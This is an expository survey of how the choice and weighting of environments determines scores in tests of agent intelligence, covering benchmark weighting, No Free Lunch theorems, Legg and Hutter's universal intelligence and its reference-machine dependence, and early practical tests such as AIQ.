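# Environment distributions in tests of agent intelligence: how the choice of environments sets the score, and what a realistic choice would include

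## How a test score depends on which environments are chosen

An intelligence test for people, animals or machines usually combines results from several tasks into one score. That score depends on the subject, but also on which tasks the testers chose and how much weight they gave each one. An *environment distribution* is a set of tasks with weights, or probabilities, that add up to 1. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) treated the choice of tasks and their probabilities as a key issue in defining intelligence in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*.

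This problem arose in human intelligence testing before computers existed. The psychologist David Wechsler thought that Alfred Binet's early tests relied too heavily on verbal skill, which put deaf people and people tested in a second language at a disadvantage, so he added non-verbal problems. A deaf person with the same abilities could score higher on Wechsler's mix. Legg and Hutter (2007) recount this history in *Universal Intelligence* before defining machine intelligence mathematically, and they call the weighting of different areas of performance a "fundamental" problem.

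### Agents, environments and value

Legg and Hutter explain their terms with a coin game. In each round, the player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the *agent*, which means anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed so far. The *environment* is whatever tosses the coins and pays out. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations (how the coins fell) and *rewards* (a dollar or nothing). The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, such as "always guess one" or "count the heads and change the guess if the coins look biased". Almost any game, puzzle or exam can be described in these terms.

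*Value* is the reward an agent can expect in one environment. In the coin game, we can measure it as average winnings per round in dollars, so it lies between 0 and 1. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so "always guess one" has a value of 0.5 and "always guess two" has a value of 0.25. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, exactly one head comes up in 18% of rounds and two heads in 81%, so "always guess one" has a value of 0.18 and "always guess two" has a value of 0.81. Which policy is better overall depends on how often the coins are fair. An agent that keeps count of the heads would approach the higher value in both cases, though it would lose some early rounds while learning which coins it has.

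A test designer must also decide how much those early rounds count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds their totals are about 90 and 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by about 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the value of late rewards is already part of each environment's definition.

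### The weighted average

With a value for every environment, the overall score is a weighted average:

S(agent) = sum over environments of weight × value

In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) calls the same formula average-case performance and lists alternatives, such as scoring an agent by its worst or best result. The average is the usual form, and it requires three choices: which environments to include, how much weight to give each, and how to put the values on one scale.

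Take two imaginary agents and three environments.

| | Pattern prediction | Maze | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for agent A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value for agent B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weights, first test | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weights, second test | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

On the first test, A scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.80, and B scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.57. On the second test, A scores 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.39, and B scores 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.63 = 0.80. The order reversed although both agents behaved exactly as before. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) formally states the general point that each set of weights produces its own ordering of the models under test.

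Which environments a test includes can matter even more than how it weights them. If the test leaves out bargaining, A scores higher than B in both remaining environments, so no weighting can put B ahead.

The scale of a task's scores can override its weight. If the bargaining task is scored out of 100, with A getting 20 and B getting 90, and the testers forget to convert these scores, then under the first set of weights A's total is 2.78 and B's is 9.48. Bargaining decides the result although its nominal weight is one tenth. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of one problem scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, where the second dominates the total. He adds that this need not be a mistake, for instance if both scores are in euros.

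Correcting for mismatched scales requires further choices. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, a 2026 benchmark for vision models whose measures have incompatible ranges, ranks the models on each task and averages the ranks. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) instead sets a tolerance level for each task and checks whether a policy is acceptable at that level. If the three environments count equally, A has the better average rank because it ranks first in two of them. With a pass mark of 0.5, B does better because it passes all three and A passes only two. The plain average also narrowly favours B, at 0.67 against 0.63.

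People can agree about which environments to include in a test but disagree about how to weight them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's idea of judging agents over a wide range of environments but rejects their reason for giving simple environments more weight.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under some weak technical conditions, any measure based on a weighted average of performance across environments equals performance in a single environment, up to a constant factor. Roughly, this environment first draws one of the others at random, with probabilities set by the weights, and then behaves like the one it drew. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to building this combined environment. The result is compatible with the earlier proof in *Intelligence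 via ultrafilters* (2019) that no single *deterministic* environment can serve as a good measure of intelligence, because the combined environment starts with a random draw.

### What the test is about, and what it contains

The *target population* is the weighted set of environments that a test's results are meant to apply to. The *test population* is the weighted set from which the test's environments are actually drawn. For example, a driving examiner wants to know how someone will drive over many years and in all weathers, but sees them drive for only forty minutes on local roads.

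METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates how long a software task an AI system can complete half the time, measuring length by the time a human professional needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data, which cover 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks. They compared three ways of weighting the tasks when judging how well a statistical model predicts success. Weighting every task equally represents a task drawn at random from the collection, while weighting every family equally represents a family drawn at random. METR uses a compromise, dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a task that stands alone, compared with 16 times as much under equal task weights and the same amount under equal family weights.

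All of this concerns the test population. The first item on Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for a valid measure is whether METR's tasks represent real tasks. They assume that the tasks do, so that they can study other items on the list.

A test population can be useful even if its proportions differ from the target's, because the results can be reweighted. Hernández-Orallo describes sorting exercises into clusters of unequal size, drawing ten from each, and then multiplying the results by cluster size. This works only for kinds of environments that the test population includes. If it has none that involve bargaining, for example, reweighting can't make up for the omission.

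How much a test score shows about wider ability also depends on who takes the test. In their survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter point out that human intelligence tests rely on the assumption that the subject is not just a collection of special-purpose procedures for standard test questions. That assumption is safe for a person, but a computer could get a respectable IQ score with one routine for number sequences and another for shape patterns, and be nearly useless at anything else. Its score would then show little about its wider ability.

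### Frequency and difficulty

An environment's frequency is how often it occurs in the target population, and its difficulty is how hard it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter also distinguish difficulty from complexity. Their example is an environment with an extremely rich structure, which is complex but completely easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They consider a problem hard when its simplest good solution is complex. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* adds that difficulty is meaningful only once someone has set how good a result must be.

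Test designers reasonably favour difficult items, because an item that everybody passes cannot separate the candidates. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) builds this preference into its weights. It gives a benchmark more weight if it still separates the top models, has results for many models, and is still used to test recent ones. These rules are good for ranking models, but none of them accounts for how often a bank needs the task done. If most of a bank's work is tasks that every model does well, the score reflects the small remainder, and a large gap between two models' scores may make little difference to the bank.

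### Weights that nobody stated

Many benchmarks report a plain average over their tasks. This is a choice of weights, because each kind of task counts in proportion to the number of tasks of that kind. *SQBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on production-style work, has 220 tasks in three layers of 100, 60 and 60, so a plain average gives the layers about 45%, 27% and 27% of the total weight rather than a third each. Under the different weightings the paper compares, the same system stays at the top, but the middle of the ranking changes. Rankings can be fairly stable when weights change. In *HandWorldBench* (2026), bounded changes to six category weights move no model by more than three places.

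Duplicating tasks has the same effect. Lin and Lin (2026) note in *Balance of Benchmarks* that under equal weighting, repeated or closely related benchmarks gain influence as their number grows. Adding a single task can reverse the ranking of agents A and B. With one task of each kind, B leads the plain average by 0.67 to 0.63. If someone adds a second pattern-prediction task much like the first, perhaps only to make the test more thorough, and both agents score as they did on the first, A leads by 0.70 to 0.63.

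Some publishers state their weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 25% of the current Intelligence Index each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Artificial Analysis announced in September 2026 that version 4.3 used different categories, weighted 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%. In *aa intelligence index*, Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's scores under the newer scheme: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, with a total of 26.0. An office manager would care mostly about the knowledge work score, and a laboratory about the science score. Publishing the weights lets readers recalculate the total, but it doesn't explain whose work is supposed to be one-quarter science.

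### Three purposes and the word "realistic"

The right weights depend on what the test is for, and at least three purposes are in play.

Legg and Hutter want to define intelligence in general, so they measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their target population is every computable environment that meets their limit on reward. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue does very badly on this measure because it plays only chess, which has a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward ranks above it. Someone looking for a strong chess opponent would rightly rank Deep Blue higher.

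Another purpose is to compare machines with humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and adapts the tests psychologists use on people. It covers ten broad abilities at 10% each, "to prioritize breadth", and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on processing speed and nothing on long-term memory storage still gets nine points for its speed, and doubts that a system that can't retain anything new counts as generally intelligent. The objection is partly to the weights and partly to averaging itself, since in any weighted average a high score on one ability can offset a zero on another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recombines the same results with geometric as well as arithmetic means. In a geometric mean the values multiply, so a single zero would make the whole score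 zero, and the calculation needs a tiny constant to prevent that.

The remaining purpose is to predict performance in use, where the target population is a particular body of work. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes a separate index for each profession, which weights capabilities by how often they appear in that field's tasks. In the finance and accounting index, for example, multi-step work with tools gets 30% of the weight. A good general score can't replace this kind of information. Ding and Wang (2026) observe in *Grounded Scaling* that a learner that does well across a whole distribution may still be undertrained for the one environment someone cares about.

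Whether an environment is "realistic" depends on which of these purposes the test serves. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues object that environments generated from short programs would almost never contain another agent, so testing on them might be like evaluating "intelligent agents for Mars". This is a strong objection if the target is life among plants, animals and people, but an empty world is realistic for a Mars rover. They object equally to simply copying the surroundings of human adults or children. That would suit a comparison with humans, but it would give up on a definition of intelligence that is not tied to our species and would be useless for agents far beyond human intelligence.

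## Weighting environments by simplicity

A test that covers every possible problem can give every agent the same score if it weights all environments equally, as a designer might do to avoid favouring any kind. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved this for programs that search a finite set of options. Legg and Hutter instead gave more weight to environments with shorter descriptions.

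### Why equal weights produce a tie

Wolpert and Macready consider a finite number of places to search, each holding one of a finite number of values. Every possible assignment of values to places is a problem, and all problems count equally. A search program checks one place at a time and chooses the next based on all the places it has checked and the values it has found. Its performance depends only on those values, not on running time, and repeat visits to a place don't count. Under these conditions, any two programs perform equally well when averaged over all problems, even if one searches at random.

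An example with three boxes in a row shows why. Each box is empty or holds one coin, so there are eight possible arrangements, and a player may open two boxes. Ann and Ben both open the left box first. Ann expects neighbouring boxes to be alike, so she opens the middle box next if she found a coin and the right box if she didn't. Ben expects neighbouring boxes to differ, so he does the opposite.

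| Left, middle, right | Coins Ann finds | Coins Ben finds |
|---|---|---|
| empty, empty, empty | 0 | 0 |
| empty, empty, coin | 1 | 0 |
| empty, coin, empty | 0 | 1 |
| empty, coin, coin | 1 | 1 |
| coin, empty, empty | 1 | 1 |
| coin, empty, coin | 1 | 2 |
| coin, coin, empty | 2 | 1 |
| coin, coin, coin | 2 | 2 |

Ann and Ben each find eight coins over the eight arrangements, an average of one per game. Whatever the left box holds, the middle box has a coin in half of the remaining arrangements, and so does the right box, so the first look doesn't help them choose the next box. Ann finds more coins than Ben only if the test leaves out the two arrangements in which every box differs from its neighbour. Over the other six, she finds seven coins and Ben finds five.

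Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when the problems in a set count equally, all search programs tie exactly when shuffling the values among the places always produces a problem in the set. The six arrangements fail this condition, because moving the coin in "empty, empty, coin" to the middle gives one of the dropped arrangements. The three arrangements with exactly one coin meet it, and Ann and Ben tie again on them with two coins each. Igel and Toussaint add that the sets of problems people care about in practice probably don't meet the condition.

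*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) extends the result from opening boxes to agents in environments that react to them. The environments are finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states and determine the next state, the observation and the reward from the current state and the agent's action. Hibbard assumes that an environment can never return to a state it has left, that the test ends before the states run out, and that all machines with the same number of states count equally. He proves that every agent's score then equals the average of the possible rewards. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, a random agent and a brilliant one both score 0.5, because nothing in the environment's past behaviour helps to predict its future behaviour. Hibbard points out that the physical universe also never returns to an earlier state, given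 the second law of thermodynamics, so that assumption is less artificial than it may look.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against reading the theorems as an argument for weighting all problems equally. He uses them to show that a program's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems it meets. One of his examples is the common practice of testing several prediction methods on held-out data and then using whichever did best. If all problems were weighted equally, choosing the method that did worst would work just as well on average. Scientists who choose the best must therefore be assuming that some problems are more likely than others, although, according to Wolpert, nobody has managed to write that assumption down.

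Anyone who wants a test to separate good agents from bad ones therefore has to choose unequal weights. Legg and Hutter also need unequal weights because they include infinitely many environments. Equal weights would add up to infinity if they were positive and to zero if they were zero. To critics who cite the no-free-lunch theorem, they reply that it doesn't apply to unequal weights. This is a good answer to the claim that a universal measure is impossible, but it doesn't justify their particular weights. Wolpert stresses that inequality by itself favours no program over another, since some unequal weightings favour Ann and others favour Ben.

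### From Occam's razor to a formula

Legg and Hutter justify their weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their example is an intelligence test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. 10 counts as correct because "add two each time" is the simpler rule.

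Sensible choices sometimes turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. Any sensible player will be saying yes every time by the thirteenth note, but at that note the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter don't want to call that intelligence, so they give simple environments more weight, which makes using Occam's razor succeed on average, even if it sometimes fails. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

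*Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, measures how simple something is by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a very short program can print it. An irregular string of the same length usually has no description much shorter than itself. For an environment, K is the length of the shortest program that specifies how it responds to an agent.

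The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter fix a *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). Switching to another universal machine changes the lengths, but no shortest description grows by more than a fixed amount. This is the *invariance theorem*, and it holds because the new machine can run any program written for the old one if a translator is placed before it. The fixed amount is the length of the translator, which may be long because it amounts to an interpreter for the old machine's programs, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes.

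Each environment then gets a weight of 2^(−K). An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit description has a weight of 1/2,048. These weights form the *universal distribution*. Each extra bit halves the weight because a bit has two possible values, so someone who wrote programs by tossing a coin would produce a given 10-bit program once in 1,024 attempts on average. No program on the reference machine is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1. Dividing every weight by this sum would make them add up to exactly 1 without changing how the agents rank.

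Putting these weights into the weighted average gives the measure that Legg and Hutter call *universal intelligence*:

Υ(agent) = sum over environments of 2^(−K(environment)) × value

The weights fall quickly with complexity. If one environment needs 20 more bits than another, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576. To make up for losing a thousandth of the possible value in a 10-bit environment, an agent would need perfect scores in about 1,049 environments of 30 bits each where it would otherwise have scored nothing.

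The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, which Hutter defined before the measure existed. AIXI starts with the weight 2^(−K) for each environment and adjusts it according to how well that environment explains what has happened so far. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate a universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

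*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the measure as a notional scale for machines of human level and beyond, with AIXI at the far end, and doesn't need exact scores. To compute scores, *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks, and whoever draws up the list must again choose the weights. Researchers have also built tests from randomly generated short programs, and the next section gives their results.

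### Too much weight on trivial environments

One objection to the universal distribution is that the simplest environments dominate the score, and very simple programs can do well in them. In one environment that Legg and Hutter describe, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. A program that alternates forever between "up" and "down" earns every available reward without learning anything. The crude learner that they rank above Deep Blue misses the pattern because its table of past results does not record its own last action.

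The alternating program wouldn't get a high score overall, because an environment that rewards *repeating* the last action is equally simple to describe, and the program would get no reward there. Legg and Hutter argue that a very high score requires good results in most simple environments and in many complex ones, which no trivial program can achieve. But a long list of memorised moves could. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a table of what AIXI would do in the first k steps scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, provided that k is large enough and rewards in the distant future count for little. Legg and Hutter had already said that they wouldn't mind, since they care about what an agent can do rather than how it does it. The table would also be far too large to build.

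The objection is stronger when the agents are good. If two agents both master every environment with a description of up to 100 bits, their scores can differ only on environments with longer descriptions. The total weight of those environments shrinks towards zero as the limit rises above 100 bits. The better agent would still score higher, but the difference might be far too small for any real test to detect.

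Hibbard argues that Legg and Hutter apply Occam's razor in the wrong place. The razor favors shorter programs when an agent is choosing among possible explanations. In a test, however, the programs are the environments the agent faces, and longer programs pose harder problems, so they should arguably count for more. He also acknowledges that short programs turn up more often in random sequences of coin tosses, and that a designer may want weights that reflect how often environments occur. In any case, if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must approach zero as complexity grows.

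His remedy is to set a minimum and a maximum complexity. The minimum removes the trivial environments, and the maximum makes the number of environments finite, so the designer can give complex environments at least as much weight as simple ones. Both parts are necessary. If the designer set a minimum of 50 bits but still halved the weight for each extra bit, a 50-bit environment would count about a million times as much as a 70-bit one, and the simplest remaining environments would still dominate the score.

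Hibbard doesn't say what the minimum should be, and the theory doesn't determine it. Minimums of 50 bits and 500 bits define different tests and could rank agents differently, so the choice of minimum could also be criticised as arbitrary. Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, because numbers let an agent recognise that a situation resembles an earlier one, much as people do. He acknowledges that this would skew the test towards environments like ours. That may be an improvement, but it changes the target population from all computable environments to those that resemble the physical world.

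### Too much depends on the reference machine

The other main objection is that the order of agents can depend on the reference machine used to define "simple", as Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, measured for instance by its number of states and symbols, and expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

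Hibbard showed how large the effect can be without such a limit. For any environment, he can modify a universal machine so that this environment far outweighs all the others combined. If the environment is chess, the one-bit program "1" runs chess on the new machine. A program that starts with between one and seven 0s followed by a 1 does nothing. A program that starts with eight 0s runs whatever follows them exactly as the old machine would. The new machine can still run everything, so it is universal, but chess now has a weight of 1/2 and all the other environments together have less than 0.01. An agent's score is half its value at chess plus less than 0.01, so Deep Blue would be close to the top.

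This is consistent with the invariance theorem. Every description except that of chess is eight bits longer than before. But a constant difference in description length changes the weight by a constant factor, and a 20-bit difference changes it by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less and values run from 0 to 1. They call a weighting universal if it gives every computable environment some positive weight and a program can approximate the weights from below. They first prove that a universal weighting stays universal if someone adds as much weight as they like to one environment and shrinks all the other weights to make room.

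They then describe an environment in which only the first action matters. One action leads to a reward of 1 in every later step ("heaven"), and another leads to a reward of 0 in every later step ("hell"). The new weighting gives this environment a share of 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01, and leaves ε for the original weighting. With ε = 0.01, an agent that starts with the heavenly action scores at least 0.99, and one that starts with the other action scores at most 0.01. Everything else the agent does can change its score by at most 0.01. The agent has no clue which action is right, as in the game with the $10 notes, but here the fatal question comes first and makes up 99% of the test.

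Their Corollary 14 uses this to give AIXI a low score. AIXI's first action under the original weighting is fixed, so they build an environment in which that action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If AIXI scored 0.9 under the original weighting and an idle agent with a different first action scored 0.2, then under the new weighting AIXI scores 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the idle agent scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992.

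Corollary 13 keeps the original measure but changes the weighting that AIXI uses to calculate which action is best. If that weighting is bad enough, AIXI's score on the original measure is within ε of the lowest possible. Under Corollary 15, every policy that a computer can carry out scores within ε of the maximum for some universal weighting. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing.

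Both of these corollaries rest on what Leike and Hutter call the *dogmatic prior*. They pick any computable policy and call it the dogma. They then define an environment that behaves like the original weighted mixture of all environments for as long as the agent follows the dogma, and that gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. If ε is 0.01, this environment gets 100 times as much weight as the original mixture. An agent that obeys the dogma sees the same things in both cases, so experience can't reduce this environment's relative weight. AIXI calculates that disobeying is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, while obeying is worth whatever the dogma would earn under the original weighting. AIXI therefore obeys for as long as it expects the dogma to earn more than 0.01.

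The dogma can perform poorly. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma gets only every third bit right. AIXI would follow the dogma and average 1/3 per bit, while an agent that tossed a coin would average 1/2.

Leike and Hutter also showed that all agents can tie again even when simpler environments get more weight. For an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of m steps, they built a universal machine on which every program starts with m extra bits. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action at one step for the other action. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so all policies get the same average score. Short programs still outweigh long ones on this machine. Unequal weights, which were Legg and Hutter's reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, therefore don't guarantee that an agent's choices affect its score.

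These results all prove that bad weightings exist and that the definition of a universal weighting doesn't exclude them. Someone who chooses a reference machine without further argument has no guarantee that the scores mean anything. But Leike and Hutter designed their machines to produce bad weightings, and they say that the ones that produce the dogmatic prior and the tie should count as unnatural. They didn't compare weightings that anyone would seriously propose, and their results are compatible with all such weightings ranking real agents in much the same order. Legg and Hutter say that the order of the simple agents they discuss is not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Experiments are needed to measure how much plausible weightings disagree.

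### Attempts to remove the dependence

For prediction, the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine matters. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by considering all the programs that could have produced it so far and giving shorter ones more weight. Leike and Hutter explain that if a computable rule fixes the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most proportional to the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the reference machine shifts this limit by a constant, and a fixed number of extra mistakes hardly matters in an infinite sequence.

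The results above show that no such theorem can exist for AIXI. A predictor sees the next bit whether its guess was right or wrong, so it can always correct itself. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its weighting makes an action look terrible, it never tries that action and never learns whether the weighting was wrong. AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward, because the threat of a bad future then has no effect. Making an agent explore more can also correct a dogma in the long run, though the exploration may lose a great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous. Neither change helps the measure, because in the trap of Corollary 14 the first action settles almost the whole score before the agent can explore.

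Another idea is to find a universal machine that is natural in some objective sense. Markus Müller tried this in a 2010 paper, which Leike and Hutter call "remarkable but unsuccessful". He considered how likely each universal machine is to simulate each other one, with shorter translators making a simulation more likely. If machines kept simulating one another at random, the share of time spent on each might settle into fixed proportions. These would give each machine a weight that nobody had chosen, but no such proportions exist.

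A more modest proposal is to pick a sensible machine and accept only other machines that have short translators to and from it. This would exclude machines on which a bizarre environment has a tiny program. Leike and Hutter object that this only shifts the choice to the first machine, since somebody still has to decide which machine is sensible.

Requiring short translators may not easily exclude a dogmatic machine, because the translators in these constructions can be short. With ε at 0.01, running the sensible machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the translator needs enough bits to describe the sensible machine, the dogma and ε, plus a constant. A dogma as simple as "do nothing" has a short description. The limit on translator length would have to be very strict to exclude such a machine, and somebody would have to choose that limit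 as well.

### Answers from 2025 and 2026

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that universal machines are not unique, then assumes a fixed one for the rest of its analysis. This is reasonable for proving theorems that hold on any universal machine, but it does not help a test designer choose one.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) turns the field's usual practice into a principle that only predictions that come out the same on every universal machine count. This works for Solomonoff's kind of prediction, but it would leave universal intelligence with no ranking of agents. Leike and Hutter proved that if one agent does better than another in some computable environment, there is a different environment in which the other does better. This second environment replays the events of the first until the two agents act differently. From then on, it always rewards the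 agent that did worse in the first environment and never rewards the other. A universal weighting can put almost all of its weight on either environment, so the choice of weighting can put either agent ahead.

Averaging over all universal machines replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studied this for prediction by mixing the predictions of all universal machines, each with its own weight. He proved that the mixture is equivalent to using a single universal machine. Different weights produce different mixtures, and any universal machine's predictions can be reproduced by some set of weights. Young regards this as a partial answer to the search for natural machines. If some group of machines is especially suitable, putting arbitrary weights on all machines won't reveal it.

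Young's method lets evidence change the choice of machine. As more sequences arrive from the same source, machines that predicted the earlier ones well gain weight in the mixture. If the machine that best describes the source starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the total extra error, compared with using that machine from the beginning, stays below 10 bits however many sequences there are. Over 1,000 sequences, that is less than 0.01 bits each. Young's results concern prediction, and he doesn't apply them to intelligence scores. A test designer could do so by fitting the weights to a collection of real environments, but would first have to decide which environments belong in it.

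*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) accepts this kind of dependence in its own measure, whose results depend on the domain of inputs and outputs, because it holds that intelligence is always relative to some domain. If the same is true of universal intelligence, the reference machine is part of the description of the target population, and a designer can defend it only by explaining why that population is of interest. To accept this, Legg and Hutter would have to give up their claim that their measure is objective and free of bias towards any culture or species.

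*Artificiality's First Exam* proposes using a large language model as the reference machine for a test based on the *C-test*, in which people or programs find the pattern in a sequence of letters. A language model that always picks its output by a fixed rule can work as a universal computer if it can keep writing and rereading its own text without limit. The original C-test instead reduced its dependence on the reference machine by using only sequences for which one explanation is much simpler than any other, so a small change in how one measures an explanation's length does not change the correct answer.

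Language models are trained mostly on text that people wrote, so patterns familiar to people would probably have short descriptions on such a machine. This would make it better suited to comparing agents with humans than to defining intelligence independently of our species. Two models trained on different text could also rank environments differently by simplicity, so anyone who reports a score would have to name the model they used.

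## Experiments in which changing the environments changed the ranking

A practical test of universal intelligence has to use a finite sample of environments and limit the time in each. Researchers proposed two such tests in 2010 and 2011. When they tried a simplified version of one, people did no better than a basic learning program. In later studies, researchers changed the environments and measured how much the scores of people and programs rose or fell.

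### From a formula to a test

The right difficulty and speed for a test depend on who takes it. A person needs seconds to choose an action, while a program may need only microseconds, and an environment that baffles one subject may be trivial for another. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test that adjusts to the subject during the test. They call it an *anytime* test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score, though the score is more reliable the longer the test runs.

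The subject starts with an environment of complexity 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. The limit grows by half with each new environment, so it passes one second after 35 increases and two minutes after 46. The complexity level rises or falls with the subject's average reward, which lies between −1 and 1. At level 10, an average reward of 0.4 raises the level by 20% to 12, and an average of −0.4 lowers it to 8. The final score is the average reward over all the environments.

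Tying the change in level to the size of the reward prevents a form of cheating. If every positive reward raised the level by one step and every negative reward lowered it by one, a subject could score 1 in an easy environment, deliberately score just below 0 in the next to return to the easy level, and repeat this for an average of about 0.5. Under Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's rule, a reward of 1 raises the level from 1 to 1.5, and returning to 1 takes a reward of about −0.67, so the same strategy would average only 0.17.

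Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also restrict which environments the test can include. An environment must be *balanced*, so that acting at random earns 0 on average, and *reward-sensitive*, so that the agent can never get stuck where its actions no longer affect its rewards. Reward-sensitivity excludes the "heaven" and "hell" environments that Leike and Hutter later used in their proofs.

This test does not give every subject the same distribution of environments. A strong subject spends much of the test in complex environments that a weak subject never reaches. Their scores are still roughly comparable, because a subject usually reaches a high level by collecting rewards at the lower levels.

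*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) stays closer to the original formula and estimates the score by sampling. Its *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ) is an agent's average reward across environments generated by random programs. Short programs are already more likely to be sampled, so the average needs no further weights.

Legg and Veness's reference machine runs BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, with an added instruction that writes a random symbol. At each step, the program can read the agent's actions and then writes a reward and an observation. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, so Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps of computation in a turn. About 90% stay within the limit. The researchers run each program twice, once with its rewards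 reversed, which gives an agent that acts at random an expected score of zero.

Legg and Veness tested a random agent and five learning programs. The simplest learner, Freq, usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations. Three others were versions of *Q-learning*, a method from 1989 that keeps a table estimating how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The fifth, MC-AIXI, approximates Hutter's AIXI. With 100,000 steps in each environment, the scores rose in the order they expected: random, Freq, the three versions of Q-learning from the plainest to the most refined, and MC-AIXI.

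That agreement is reassuring only if the expectation was right. The order also depended on the length of the test, even though the programs came from the same distribution. With fewer steps in each environment, all the learners scored lower and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, because its complex model of the environment takes a long time to learn. The other agents stayed in the same order.

Small changes to the reference machine made little difference to Legg and Veness's results. They varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 2 to 20 and swapped the order of observations and rewards. They describe their experiment as one data point because they tested only variants of a single machine. It doesn't show how much the results would differ between two very different but equally reasonable machines.

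Legg and Veness also looked at the environments themselves. Programs of fewer than five symbols produced nothing very interesting, but a good part of the total weight fell on programs of 20 symbols or more. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them. They tested no people, but their reaction suggests that people might find much of the test bewildering.

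### Humans against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave people and a Q-learning agent the same exercises. They used a simplified form of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test, with fixed difficulty levels instead of ones that adapt to the subject.

Each environment is a small network of cells. The subject chooses actions to move between cells, and can always stay where it is. Two other agents, called Good and Evil, move around the network too. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. Both endlessly repeat the same randomly generated list of actions, but they start in different cells, so they can follow different routes. The subject sees where they are but has to work out which is Good and where it will go next. The average reward can range from −1 to 1, and moving at random earns 0 on average.

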